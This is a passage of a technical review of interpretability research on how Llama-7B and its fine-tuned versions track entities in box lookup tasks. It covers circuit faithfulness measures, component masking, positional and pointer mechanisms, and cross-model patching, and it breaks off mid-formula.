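*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports a closely parallel result. A first set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin. A larger set of 189 heads exceeded the intact model's margin, with +0.89 against +0.55 on one kind of label and +1.26 against +1.14 on another. Random sets scored −0.64 and −0.98. In that study too, the circuit's score kept rising past the intact model's as the circuit grew, so matching the intact model did not show that the search was finished.

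Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, argue that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two separate aims. One is to find components that help the model do a task. The other is to find everything that affects its behaviour on the task, including what makes it fail. They give each aim its own measure, taken over circuits of many sizes:

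$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk,$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the model's connections. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rises when a circuit outperforms the model, so a score like 1.17 counts in its favour. CMD (circuit-model distance) should be as low as possible, and there 1.17 counts as an error of 0.17. The Llama-7B study looked for heads of the first kind and then judged them by whether they matched the model, which belongs to the second aim. Mueller and colleagues regard this mixture as common, and four of the five people behind the Llama-7B study are among them.

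### Other tests and other circuits

Faithfulness scores can depend heavily on details of the test. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. They varied whether to ablate heads or individual connections, what to replace the original activations with, and whether to distinguish token positions. Replacing activations with averages gave higher scores than replacing them with activations from other prompts. Prakash and colleagues used averages, so their faithfulness score of 0.66 might be lower if they had used activations from other prompts.

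They did do one thing that Miller and colleagues later recommended, which is to test a circuit at the level at which it is specified. Their circuit is specified as a list of heads at positions, and they ablated heads at positions. But this leaves all the connections among the 72 nodes intact, including any that are not part of the account in which group D feeds C, C feeds B and B feeds A. The 0.66 is therefore stronger evidence for the list of heads than for the proposed connections between the groups. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using the MIB measures, counts a node as equivalent to all its outgoing connections. By that count, the circuit has many more connections than the diagram shows.

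Without running the test on Llama-7B, it is hard to predict what testing the connections alone would show, because results from other models conflict. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections that the search had selected. They tested sequence copying in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 small, where testing connections gave higher scores than testing heads.

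Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the same search several times and found different circuits that did the same job. They conclude that a search finds just one of many equally valid circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this non-uniqueness, and describes it as strong when two faithful circuits share few connections. The Llama-7B study contains some evidence of the weaker kind. The 175-node set that scored 0.77 includes only 54 of the original circuit's 72 nodes, so the other 18 aren't essential, at least when enough other nodes are present.

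These criticisms apply to the exact score and to the idea of a single correct circuit. The result is still meaningful because the random circuits went through the same test and scored 0.00. If the test were so lenient that almost any 72 nodes would pass, the random circuits should have passed too, or at least scored as well as guessing. Another method might change the 0.66 to 0.55 or 0.75, but it would have to treat the two kinds of circuit very differently to close the gap.

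### How compact the lookup is

In Llama-7B, a few heads (72 nodes) are enough to reach the model's usual accuracy, with every MLP layer kept and the other heads contributing their average output. These nodes probably don't include everything that helps the model, and no one has shown that they reproduce its mistakes.

The evidence also leans towards compactness on whether other parts of the model can take over from the circuit, though this is less settled. Removing group A, B or C reduces the full model's performance to around the level of guessing or below, as expected if the lookup had no adequate substitute for them, but group D does have a substitute. The case for compactness would be stronger with two further controls, one removing all 72 nodes together and another removing the same number of nodes from the same layers and positions.

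Neither answer covers the MLP layers. The experiments show that the movement of information between tokens is compact in Llama-7B's box lookups, but not whether the processing at each token is compact too. That processing could be quite diffuse without changing any of the numbers above.

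## What the heads pass on, and how it holds up as the list of entities grows

Path patching showed that information in Llama-7B moves from a clause in the list to the label in the question, then to the last token, where it directs attention back to the object. The search didn't show what that information is. Groups B and C could be forwarding the object itself, the label of the box, or a position such as "third in the list".

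### Prompts that pull the hypotheses apart

Prakash and colleagues distinguished between the three possibilities with *desiderata-based component masking* (DCM), which Davies and colleagues introduced in 2023. A desideratum is a set of triples, each made of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. If some heads carry a certain kind of information, replacing their outputs on the original prompt with their outputs on the alternate prompt should make the model give the target answer.

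In the published example (shortened to three boxes), the original prompt lists a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z. The question is about Box X, so the normal answer is "document". The alternate prompt lists a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. All three tests use these two lists, but the question in the alternate prompt differs.

| Test | The alternate asks about | Answer if the heads carry the object | Answer if they carry the label | Answer if they carry the position | Target |
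|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup | none (no Box B in the original) | pot | cup |
| Label | Box Y | none (no Box Y in the alternate) | pot | none (Box Y has no place in the alternate) | pot |
| Position | Box C | computer | none (no Box C in the original) | cross | cross |

In the position test, the alternate run ends with "computer", the third object in its list. If the patched heads carry the position "third", group A should now attend to the third object in the original list, and the model should answer "cross". The alternate prompt never mentions a cross and the original question wasn't about Box Z, so the patched position is the most likely source of that answer.

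In the label test, the alternate prompt deliberately asks about a box that isn't in its own list. That box has no correct object and no position in the list, so its label is all that the heads could bring over.

### Learning which heads to replace

Several heads may carry a signal jointly, in which case replacing one of them does little. Trying every combination isn't practical either, since 40 heads have about a trillion subsets. DCM learns the combination by gradient descent. It gives each head $i$ a mask value $W_i$ and minimizes

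$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - W_i),$$

where the logit is the model's score for the target answer before it turns scores into probabilities. The form of the penalty implies that $W_i = 1$ leaves head $i$ alone and $W_i = 0$ replaces its output. Prakash and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so replacing a head costs 0.01, and the head has to raise the target's logit by at least that much to be worth including. They trained separate masks for the three desiderata within each group of the circuit, using 1,000 examples and two passes over the data.

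This penalty is small. A rise of 0.01 in the logit improves the target's odds by about 1%, and replacing all 40 heads in group A adds a penalty of only 0.4. The mask is therefore better at finding heads that help at all than at finding the ones that matter most. A larger $\lambda$ might have led it to select fewer heads.

### What each group carries

| Group | Name | Heads in the group | Heads selected by the mask | What they carry |
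|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Value fetcher | 40 | 40 | the correct object |
| B | Position transmitter | 7 | 5 | the object's position |
| C | Position detector | 20 | 14 | the object's position |
| D | Structure reader | 5 | – | not established |

Prakash and colleagues then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this ten times with different samples. Group A responded mainly to the object test, and groups B and C mainly to the position test. The groups had the same roles in the fine-tuned models.

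The result for group A is mostly a sanity check, since those heads attend to the object and write directly to the output. The result for groups B and C is more surprising. If they had been passing the object forward, the object test should have changed the answer, and if they had been passing the label, the label test should have. The model seems to work out where the object is in the list, send that position to the last token, and only then fetch the object.

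Group D responded to none of the tests. It is named for its heads' tendency to attend mainly to the tokens of their own clause, and Prakash and colleagues write in their slides that its function "remains mystery". The null result is hard to interpret because the components that can stand in for group D would still supply the original information after a patch, which could hide any contribution from group D. Group D could also carry one of the three kinds of information in a form that group C uses only in combination with something else.

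The heads are also less specialized than their names suggest. Four of the seven position transmitters belong to at least one other group. Two of them, head 0 and head 14 in layer 13, are position detectors when active at the label in the question. Perhaps these heads do something generic, such as copying whatever an earlier label token has collected, and which step they carry out depends on where in the prompt they are active.

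### What "position" means

"Third in the list" could mean the third clause, a certain number of tokens from the start, or a certain distance from the end. To narrow this down, Prakash and colleagues changed the alternate prompts in eleven ways and patched the position-carrying heads of group B again.

| Change to the alternate prompt | How often the model gave the target |
|---|---|
| Filler text at the start | 0.35 |
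| Filler text at the end | 0.34 |
| Extra words between object and box | 0.38 |
| No commas between clauses | 0.38 |
| Extra comma after each object | 0.36 |
| An extra object and box at the end | 0.31 |
| An extra object and box at the start | 0.25 |
| Three empty boxes mentioned before the queried one | 0.20 |
| Queried object "not in" its box | 0.18 |
| Label before object in the queried clause | 0.16 |
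| "Incorrect box segment" | 0.16 |

Filler text at the start of the prompt shifts every token after it, but the scores are almost the same as with filler at the end, so the signal probably isn't a raw token count. Changing the clauses themselves affects the scores more. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the object-box pairings from the start of the prompt and also tracks the kind of relation each clause expresses.

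The two rows with an extra object and box fit counting from the start, given their targets. When the extra pair is at the end, the target is the object that counting from the start would pick. When it is at the start, the example asks about the fifth of eight boxes, but the target is the fourth object in the original list. Counting from the start would pick the fifth, so a lower score is expected. The score of 0.25 is still well above what a precise count would give, since it should rarely pick the fourth object.

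All of this is weak evidence. Guessing would score 0.14, so the lowest scores are about what a patch that only scrambled the signal would get. Even at the highest scores, the patch failed to produce the target in more than 60% of cases. Some of those failures have explanations that don't count against the finding. Llama-7B misses a third of these questions without any patching, and the two unpatched heads in group B may continue to supply the original position. But the table has no row for unmodified alternate prompts, so it doesn't show how much each change lowered the score. Two of the published examples also appear to contain errors, because their targets are one place away from where the queried box's position would point. These two examples score 0.16 and 0.36.

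### Binding IDs and lookbacks

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, give a more abstract account in which the model tags both members of a pair with the same *binding ID*. They write $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$ for the vectors that represent entity $e$ and attribute $a$ with ID $k$. The model pairs the entity and attribute whose IDs match, so swapping the IDs of two attributes swaps the entities they are paired with. The argument rests on factorizability, which lets a vector from one context replace the corresponding vector in another, and position independence, which means that moving the vectors along with their IDs doesn't change the pairings. An ID is therefore not a place in the text, although a model could assign IDs in the order in which pairs appear. In that case, patching in "ID 3" would also make the model answer "cross", and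 the position test couldn't distinguish an ID from a place. Prakash and colleagues suggest further investigation of the connection between binding IDs and their circuit.

*Lookbacks* may explain how the model uses such information after storing it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarizes the idea. The model gathers information about a pair at one of the pair's tokens, where it serves as an address. A later token holds a pointer, and attention retrieves the contents of the address that matches it. In Llama-7B, the pointer would be what group B writes at the last token, and the address would be whatever makes the right object's key match group A's queries, which has not been identified. The lookback experiments also support a positional signal, but they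 covered only two or three groups of entities and only questions about the last entity in a group.

### Three ways to find the same item

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether models can still rely on position when a list is long. (Geiger worked on both this study and the lookback study, so the group is partly revising its own account.) They describe three mechanisms that could retrieve the answer to a question such as "Which box is the pen in?"

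With the *positional mechanism*, the model finds that the pen is in, say, the third clause and retrieves the box in that clause. With the *lexical mechanism*, it uses the word "pen" to retrieve the box bound to it. With the *reflexive mechanism*, it first obtains a pointer to the answer's token, then follows it back to that token.

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes before the label that the question mentions. In "the cup is in Box B", the vector at "cup" can't contain the label, so the model can't find "cup" by matching labels. But it can store a pointer to "cup" at the label. When the question repeats the label, the model retrieves that pointer, copies it to the last token and uses it to find "cup".

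In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of prompts in which they come apart. Here is one of their examples, with four objects and four boxes:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottle in Box C | bottle in Box Q |
| 2 | pen in Box A | ball in Box A |
| 3 | ball in Box Q | pen in Box C |
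| 4 | rock in Box N | rock in Box N |
| Question | Where is the rock? | Where is the pen? |
| Correct answer | N | C |

They run the model on both prompts, then replace the vector at the last token of the original run with the one from the counterfactual run. What the model answers next depends on which signal in that vector it follows:

- The pen is third in the counterfactual list. A positional signal therefore leads to the third box in the original list, which is Q.
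- A lexical signal carries "pen", and the original list puts the pen in A.
- A reflexive signal points to the token "C", so the answer is C.
- If the patch has no effect, the answer remains N.

In Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small open models, signals of this kind accumulate at the last token in layers 16 to 18, and the model then retrieves the answer. Patching after that would only copy the retrieved answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched each model at the last layer before retrieval.

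The model might also answer "C" because the patched vector already contains the answer rather than a pointer, since C is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual prompts so that their answers didn't appear anywhere in the original prompt. When they patched at the usual layer, the model no longer gave the counterfactual answer, as one would expect if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point at. When they patched one layer later, it did give that answer, so the first result wasn't due to a general reluctance to name something absent from the prompt.

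### Position in lists of up to 20 groups

The experiments covered nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did a box task and a task about musicians. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more tasks, set in contexts such as chemistry experiments and Python dictionaries.

With 20 groups of entities in the list, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers were items close to the one the positional signal indicated, so the signal was still present but had become imprecise. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations also recognized the first and last groups easily but tended to confuse the middle ones.

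The mechanism that compensates for this depends on where the answer is within its clause. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer comes first and on the lexical one if it comes last. It uses both if the answer is in the middle of a three-part clause.

The 20% figure applies when an experimenter has made the three signals disagree, so it doesn't mean that position helps with only a fifth of ordinary questions. In a normal prompt the signals agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with whichever other signal was dominant, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that both indicated. An imprecise positional signal may be quite useful when another signal can identify the exact item.

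To see how the signals combine, they fitted a simple formula to the model's scores. For the candidate answer in group $i$, the predicted score is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\},$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ changes with the place in the list. The other two terms add to the score of exactly one group each, because $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. With 20 groups, this makes 44 fitted numbers for 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, with 150 patched runs for each combination.

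The next table compares versions of this formula with Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on the music task. A score of 1 means the predicted distribution over the candidate answers is identical to the model's.

| Version | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
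| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as an exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every candidate equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the full formula as agreeing with the next-token distributions 95% of the time. This figure is a similarity score (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not a rate of correct predictions. They computed it on distributions restricted to the listed candidates and then averaged over many runs, so the formula could fit these averages well and still often be wrong about individual prompts. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were only slightly lower, between 0.92 and 0.95.

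The paper calls exact position the prevailing view, and it does worse than treating every candidate as equally likely. That comparison is a bit harsh, because exact position puts all its probability on one item and is heavily penalized for near misses. Spreading the probability over nearby positions raises the scores to between 0.69 and 0.84 without adding any other mechanism. The table supports the claim that position alone isn't enough, but much of the prevailing view's error came from assuming that position is precise.

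Because longer lists also make longer prompts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether length caused the decline. They padded the shorter lists with sentences that mention no entities until the prompts were as long as those with 20 groups. The pattern still mainly followed the number of groups.

With about 10,000 tokens of padding, the lexical mechanism weakened in Gemma-2-2B, and the positional signal became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

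### Back to the seven boxes

According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, both Prakash and colleagues and a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues found a positional mechanism in lists of seven, but with low faithfulness. Low faithfulness here means that position alone doesn't predict very well what the model does after a patch, whereas in the ablation tests faithfulness referred to the circuit's accuracy. The scores of 0.38 and below in the follow-up tests fit that description, but a circuit can still contain the right heads when the description of what they carry is incomplete.

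The three tests on Llama-7B were very unlikely to reveal a reflexive pointer because their alternate prompts used different objects from the original. A pointer to "computer" would have had no target in a list of a document, a pot and a cross. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the targets of the lexical and reflexive signals in the same way, their models relied on position alone. The position test therefore shows that groups B and C carry positional information, but it does not rule out that they also carry a pointer.

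There are reasons to suspect that they do. Prakash and colleagues put each object before its label and asked for the object, and the newer models relied on the reflexive mechanism in this arrangement. The route is similar too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell to 6%. Group C's heads make the same kind of connection in Llama-7B, and putting a pointer at the label would require attention within the clause like group D's. This remains a guess, because Llama-7B wasn't among the nine models and an older model may well work differently.

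The blurred positional signal could also explain the puzzling 0.25 in the follow-up tests, where the target was one place away from the item found by counting from the start. If Llama-7B's signal spreads to neighbouring items, the model should pick such a target fairly often.

### Several mechanisms, but how many heads?

A mechanism in this sense is a kind of signal, not a set of components, so finding three of them doesn't necessarily support the diffuseness view. One vector can hold several signals at once, and a head that copies the vector may copy all of them. If groups B and C turned out to carry pointers as well as positions, the circuit would still have 72 nodes and reach an accuracy of 0.66.

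The newer experiments replace the entire residual stream at the last token. This shows which signals are present and at which layers, but not how many heads produce them.

The evidence on compactness is mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, reflexive information at the entity tokens matters in layers 6 to 12, and positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. Each head belongs to a single layer, so the heads that read reflexive information must be mostly different from those that read the other two kinds. A model that uses all three mechanisms may therefore need more heads than one that relies on position alone.

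However, the signals seem to converge. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token of Gemma-2-2B from attending to the queried word in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after that word lowered it to 8%. So nearly all the information needed to answer passes through one or two tokens of the question. Llama-7B has a similar bottleneck at the label in the question, where nothing else seems able to replace group C. Any backup mechanism there apparently depends on the same label.

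Prakash and colleagues found and tested the circuit with exactly seven boxes, so their results don't show whether its 72 nodes would be enough for a longer list. One could run the same nodes on lists of 20 and patch groups B and C with alternate prompts that reuse the original objects in a different order. This would show whether those heads carry a pointer and whether the circuit needs more heads once position becomes unreliable.

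## Comparing Llama-7B with its fine-tuned versions

Prakash and colleagues originally looked for the circuit to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at entity tracking. Llama-7B answers 66% of the box questions correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answer 82% correctly. The fine-tuned models could be using a different circuit, or the same circuit could be working better. Which is true also matters for the compactness finding, because a circuit that is still there after further training is less likely to be an accident of one set of weights.

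### Three fine-tuned models

Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT. It scores 0.67 on the box task, practically the same as Llama-7B.

Goat-7B, from *Goat* (Liu and Low, 2023), is one of the two arithmetic models. It is Llama-7B fine-tuned on about a million arithmetic questions and answers generated with a Python script. The answers to harder questions include worked steps. For 397 × 4429, for example, the model learns to write 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7), expand this into three products, and add them up one at a time.

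Liu and Low used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has a rank of at most 64 in Goat. They applied this only to the matrices that attention heads use for queries, keys, values and outputs. Goat's MLP layers therefore have the same weights as Llama's. They may receive different inputs, but any improvement must start in the attention heads.

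Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B ("fine-tuned Llama on arithmetic tasks") on the same data as Goat but without LoRA, so its MLP layers could change too. Both models score 0.82.

It is not clear why training on arithmetic should help a model track what is in boxes. The worked solutions may help because they involve a lot of copying. Liu and Low describe several of the steps as copying, and Llama treats every digit as a separate token, so the model has to repeatedly fetch the right digit from its place in an earlier number. This might exercise the same heads that fetch an object by its position in a list. Training a model on arithmetic answers without the worked steps could test this.

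### The original circuit in the new models

With only Llama's 72 nodes active and every other head ablated, Vicuna scores 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the full model, a faithfulness of 0.97. Under the same conditions, Goat scores 0.73, compared with 0.82 for its full model (0.89), and FLoat scores 0.72, compared with 0.82 (0.88). Random circuits of the same size score 0.01 or less in all three models.

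The Vicuna result is the least surprising, since fine-tuning hardly affected its performance on the task. Goat and FLoat, the arithmetic models, are more informative. Their accuracy is 16 percentage points higher than Llama's, but when only the original circuit's nodes are running, Goat leads Llama by 7 points and FLoat by 6. The remaining 9 or 10 points depend on heads outside that circuit. The original circuit therefore accounts for most of the two models' accuracy but less than half of their improvement over Llama.

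This test measures only whether the 72 nodes are enough. Prakash and colleagues don't report removing them from the fine-tuned models, so those models might do quite well without them.

### New searches in Goat and FLoat

Prakash and colleagues also repeated the path patching search from scratch in both arithmetic models. They again found four groups, at the same token positions and with the same types of connection, but each circuit has 175 nodes.

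| Group | Llama | Goat | Shared by Llama and Goat | FLoat | Shared by Llama and FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of Llama's and conclude that fine-tuning inserts additional components. But each larger circuit lacks 18 of the 72 original nodes, 13 of them in group A. FLoat's circuit lacks head 3 in layer 21, which they use to illustrate group A in Llama.

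Some of the missing heads are still in the fine-tuned circuits but in a different group. Five of Llama's group A heads appear in Goat's group B, which is active at the same token. Counting heads by position and ignoring groups raises the overlap to 59 for Goat and 55 for FLoat. By either count, the circuits are clearly related, since unrelated sets of these sizes would share only about four nodes.

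The difference in size is much harder to interpret, because the searches in Goat and FLoat started with 200 heads and the search in Llama with only 90. Pruning kept 80% of the heads in Llama and 87.5% in each arithmetic model. If Llama's search had also started with 200 heads and kept 80%, its circuit would have had 160 heads. Pruning would probably have kept less than 80%, because lower-ranked heads tend to matter less, but nobody has reported the result of such a search.

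Running each model with the other models' circuits is a better test of whether the extra heads are new. The scores below are accuracies.

| Model | All heads | Llama's 72 nodes | Goat's 175 nodes | FLoat's 175 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

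Llama scores higher with Goat's nodes than with its own 72, so at least some of the extra nodes were already useful before the arithmetic fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have made them more important.

The same column suggests another explanation for Goat's improvement. Llama is only 4 points behind Goat when both run with just Goat's 175 nodes, but 16 points behind with all heads running. Activating the other heads lowers Llama's score by 11 points but doesn't lower Goat's. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped Goat largely by making its other heads less disruptive, and only partly by strengthening the circuit. With FLoat's nodes, however, Llama scores 0.69 and FLoat 0.82, so most of the gap between these two models remains when the other heads are ablated. Both kinds of change may have occurred in Goat and FLoat, in different proportions.

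Some of the differences between circuits could also be noise from the search. Goat and FLoat were trained on the same data, but their circuits share only 113 of 175 nodes in a group-by-group comparison of the published lists of heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeating a search in the same model can produce different circuits that work equally well. A second search in Llama, starting from 200 heads, would show how many of the differences are due to fine-tuning.

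### Redundancy after arithmetic training

Prakash and colleagues ran the completeness test on the new circuits, removing each group from the circuit and from the full model. Each cell in the table lists the full model's accuracy without that group, followed by the circuit's.

| Group removed | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.08 |
| B | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.11 |
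| C | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.07 |
| D | 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.57 |

The arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, keep more of their accuracy than Llama when the group A heads are removed, even though they lose 68 heads each and Llama loses only 40. FLoat still answers 51% of the questions correctly, and Goat answers 41%. Guessing would give 14%. Llama keeps about a tenth of its advantage over guessing, while Goat keeps 40% and FLoat 54%.

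FLoat's circuit drops to 0.08 without group A, so the heads that compensate for its loss in the full model must be outside the 175 nodes. Those heads can replace much of group A, which is evidence against compactness whether they always contribute or only act as backups.

This redundancy seems to be limited to the last step, in which heads fetch the object. Removing group B or C from either arithmetic model reduces accuracy to about chance or below. So the information about which object to fetch still depends on a fairly small set of heads, as it does in Llama.

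The arithmetic models are therefore weaker counterexamples to the diffuseness view than the base model is. They answer more questions correctly, but they need more heads to reach their full accuracy and can do more without the identified heads. Their circuits are still small, at 0.3% of all nodes, or 96 of the 1,024 heads at the last token in Goat's case. However, removing group A to switch off the lookup would be much less effective in FLoat than in Llama.

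The evidence that models become more redundant as they get better at a task is thin, because it comes from one base model and two fine-tuned versions trained on the same data. It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning caused the redundancy. One could test this by removing Goat's 68 group A heads from Llama and seeing whether Llama also keeps some of its accuracy.

### Moving activations between models

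To find out which step improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP). Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, whereas CMAP uses two models and one prompt. In the comparison with Goat, it works as follows:

1. Run Goat on a box prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of those heads with the saved ones.
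3. Let the rest of Llama recompute, and check whether it now gives the right answer.

They patched the heads that component masking had linked to each group's main role (56 of the 68 in Goat's group A and 15 of the 28 in its group B). They patched every head in group D, whose role they couldn't establish. They repeated the whole experiment with FLoat.

Patching group A's outputs raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching group B's outputs also raised it substantially, but not to that level. Prakash and colleagues don't report a comparable gain for groups C and D.

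The group A result doesn't show whether group A itself improved with fine-tuning or just received better queries. These heads fetch the object and write directly to the output, so replacing their outputs in Llama with those of another model comes close to giving Llama that model's answer. Suppose Llama would have fetched "hat" on some prompt and Goat fetches "cup", the correct object. Goat's group A outputs then carry "cup", and Llama will probably output "cup" regardless of why Goat fetched the correct object.

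Patching group B is a better test because Llama's own group A still has to find the object. It does so more often with the fine-tuned model's group B outputs, so part of the improvement arises in group B or earlier. Llama can also use this improved signal without any arithmetic training of its own. Prakash and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models could have come to encode information in a completely different form, which would have made the patching fail. Its success is more striking for FLoat, because fine-tuning could change all of FLoat's weights, while Goat kept most of Llama's.

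This result is in slight tension with the earlier tests of what each group carries, in which Goat's position-carrying heads did about as well as Llama's and only FLoat's did better. Goat's group A, by contrast, was up to 20% better at producing the right object. The discrepancy may be because those tests used the heads selected in Llama, whereas CMAP used the heads selected in Goat's larger group B. The improvement could be in the heads that only Goat's circuit includes.

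Two further experiments would make these results easier to interpret. Copying Llama's outputs into Goat would test whether Goat's advantage depends on these heads, which copying in the other direction can't show. Copying the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads from Goat into Llama would show how much of the gain is specific to the circuit.

### Does arithmetic training improve entity tracking in general?

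Prakash and colleagues linked the higher scores of Goat and FLoat to an earlier finding by Kim and Schuster that models trained on structured data, such as code, were better at entity tracking. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing base models with versions trained further on code or mathematics. They used the original box task, which includes an instruction, two worked examples and operations.

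The advantage of FLoat over Llama almost disappears on this task.

| | Llama-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No operation affects the queried box | 97.93% | 89.33% |
| At least one operation affects it | 4.34% | 5.85% |
| All questions | 28.67% | 27.55% |

The base model is almost perfect on the lookups in the first row, and arithmetic training makes it worse. FLoat is slightly better in the second row, but neither model beats a baseline that randomly chooses up to three of the objects mentioned with the box.

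Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal warn that their scores may not match those of Prakash and colleagues because the tasks differ. The original wording lets a model answer by continuing a repeated phrase, and the worked examples demonstrate the expected answer. With that kind of help, Llama can evidently do lookups very well, so its 66% in the other format partly reflects difficulty with an unusual prompt. Arithmetic training may have made the model better at handling that prompt rather than at tracking entities.

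Training on mathematics did not clearly benefit other models either. OpenMathMistral, a version of Mistral trained on 1.8 million solutions to mathematics problems, did worse than its base model in most cases. DeepSeek-Math performed about as well as the code-trained model it started from. Llemma 34B, a mathematics model built on Code Llama, scored 47.86% on questions that require updates, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama. Training on large amounts of code helped more consistently, particularly in larger models.

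Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal acknowledge that this comparison isn't an entirely fair test of training on mathematics. OpenMathMistral had about a hundredth as much extra training data as Code Llama, and the mathematics models with more data had already trained on code. But even if training on mathematics helps in some circumstances, an improvement from 0.66 to 0.82 on one reworded lookup task is weak evidence that training on arithmetic improves entity tracking more broadly.

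None of this contradicts the circuit findings, but it narrows what they explain, because they concern how the models answer the reworded questions. If Prakash and colleagues found the source of FLoat's improvement, the improvement is in the kind of lookup those questions require.

### Fine-tuning on tasks the base model does badly

The title *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* is more general than the paper's result, and Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models need to be studied to establish how typical that result is. They also cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning small, artificially constructed transformers rarely alters the capabilities they already have.

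In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that such studies examine tasks the base model already does well, or fine-tune it on general data. They instead trained models directly on mathematical tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
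| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.75% | 95.75% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

They followed circuits through ten checkpoints of fine-tuning, mainly in Pythia-1.4B, with further comparisons in models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components, which is much faster than patching each one, and kept the top 5% as the circuit.

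To measure how much a circuit changes, they used

$$r = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,S},$$

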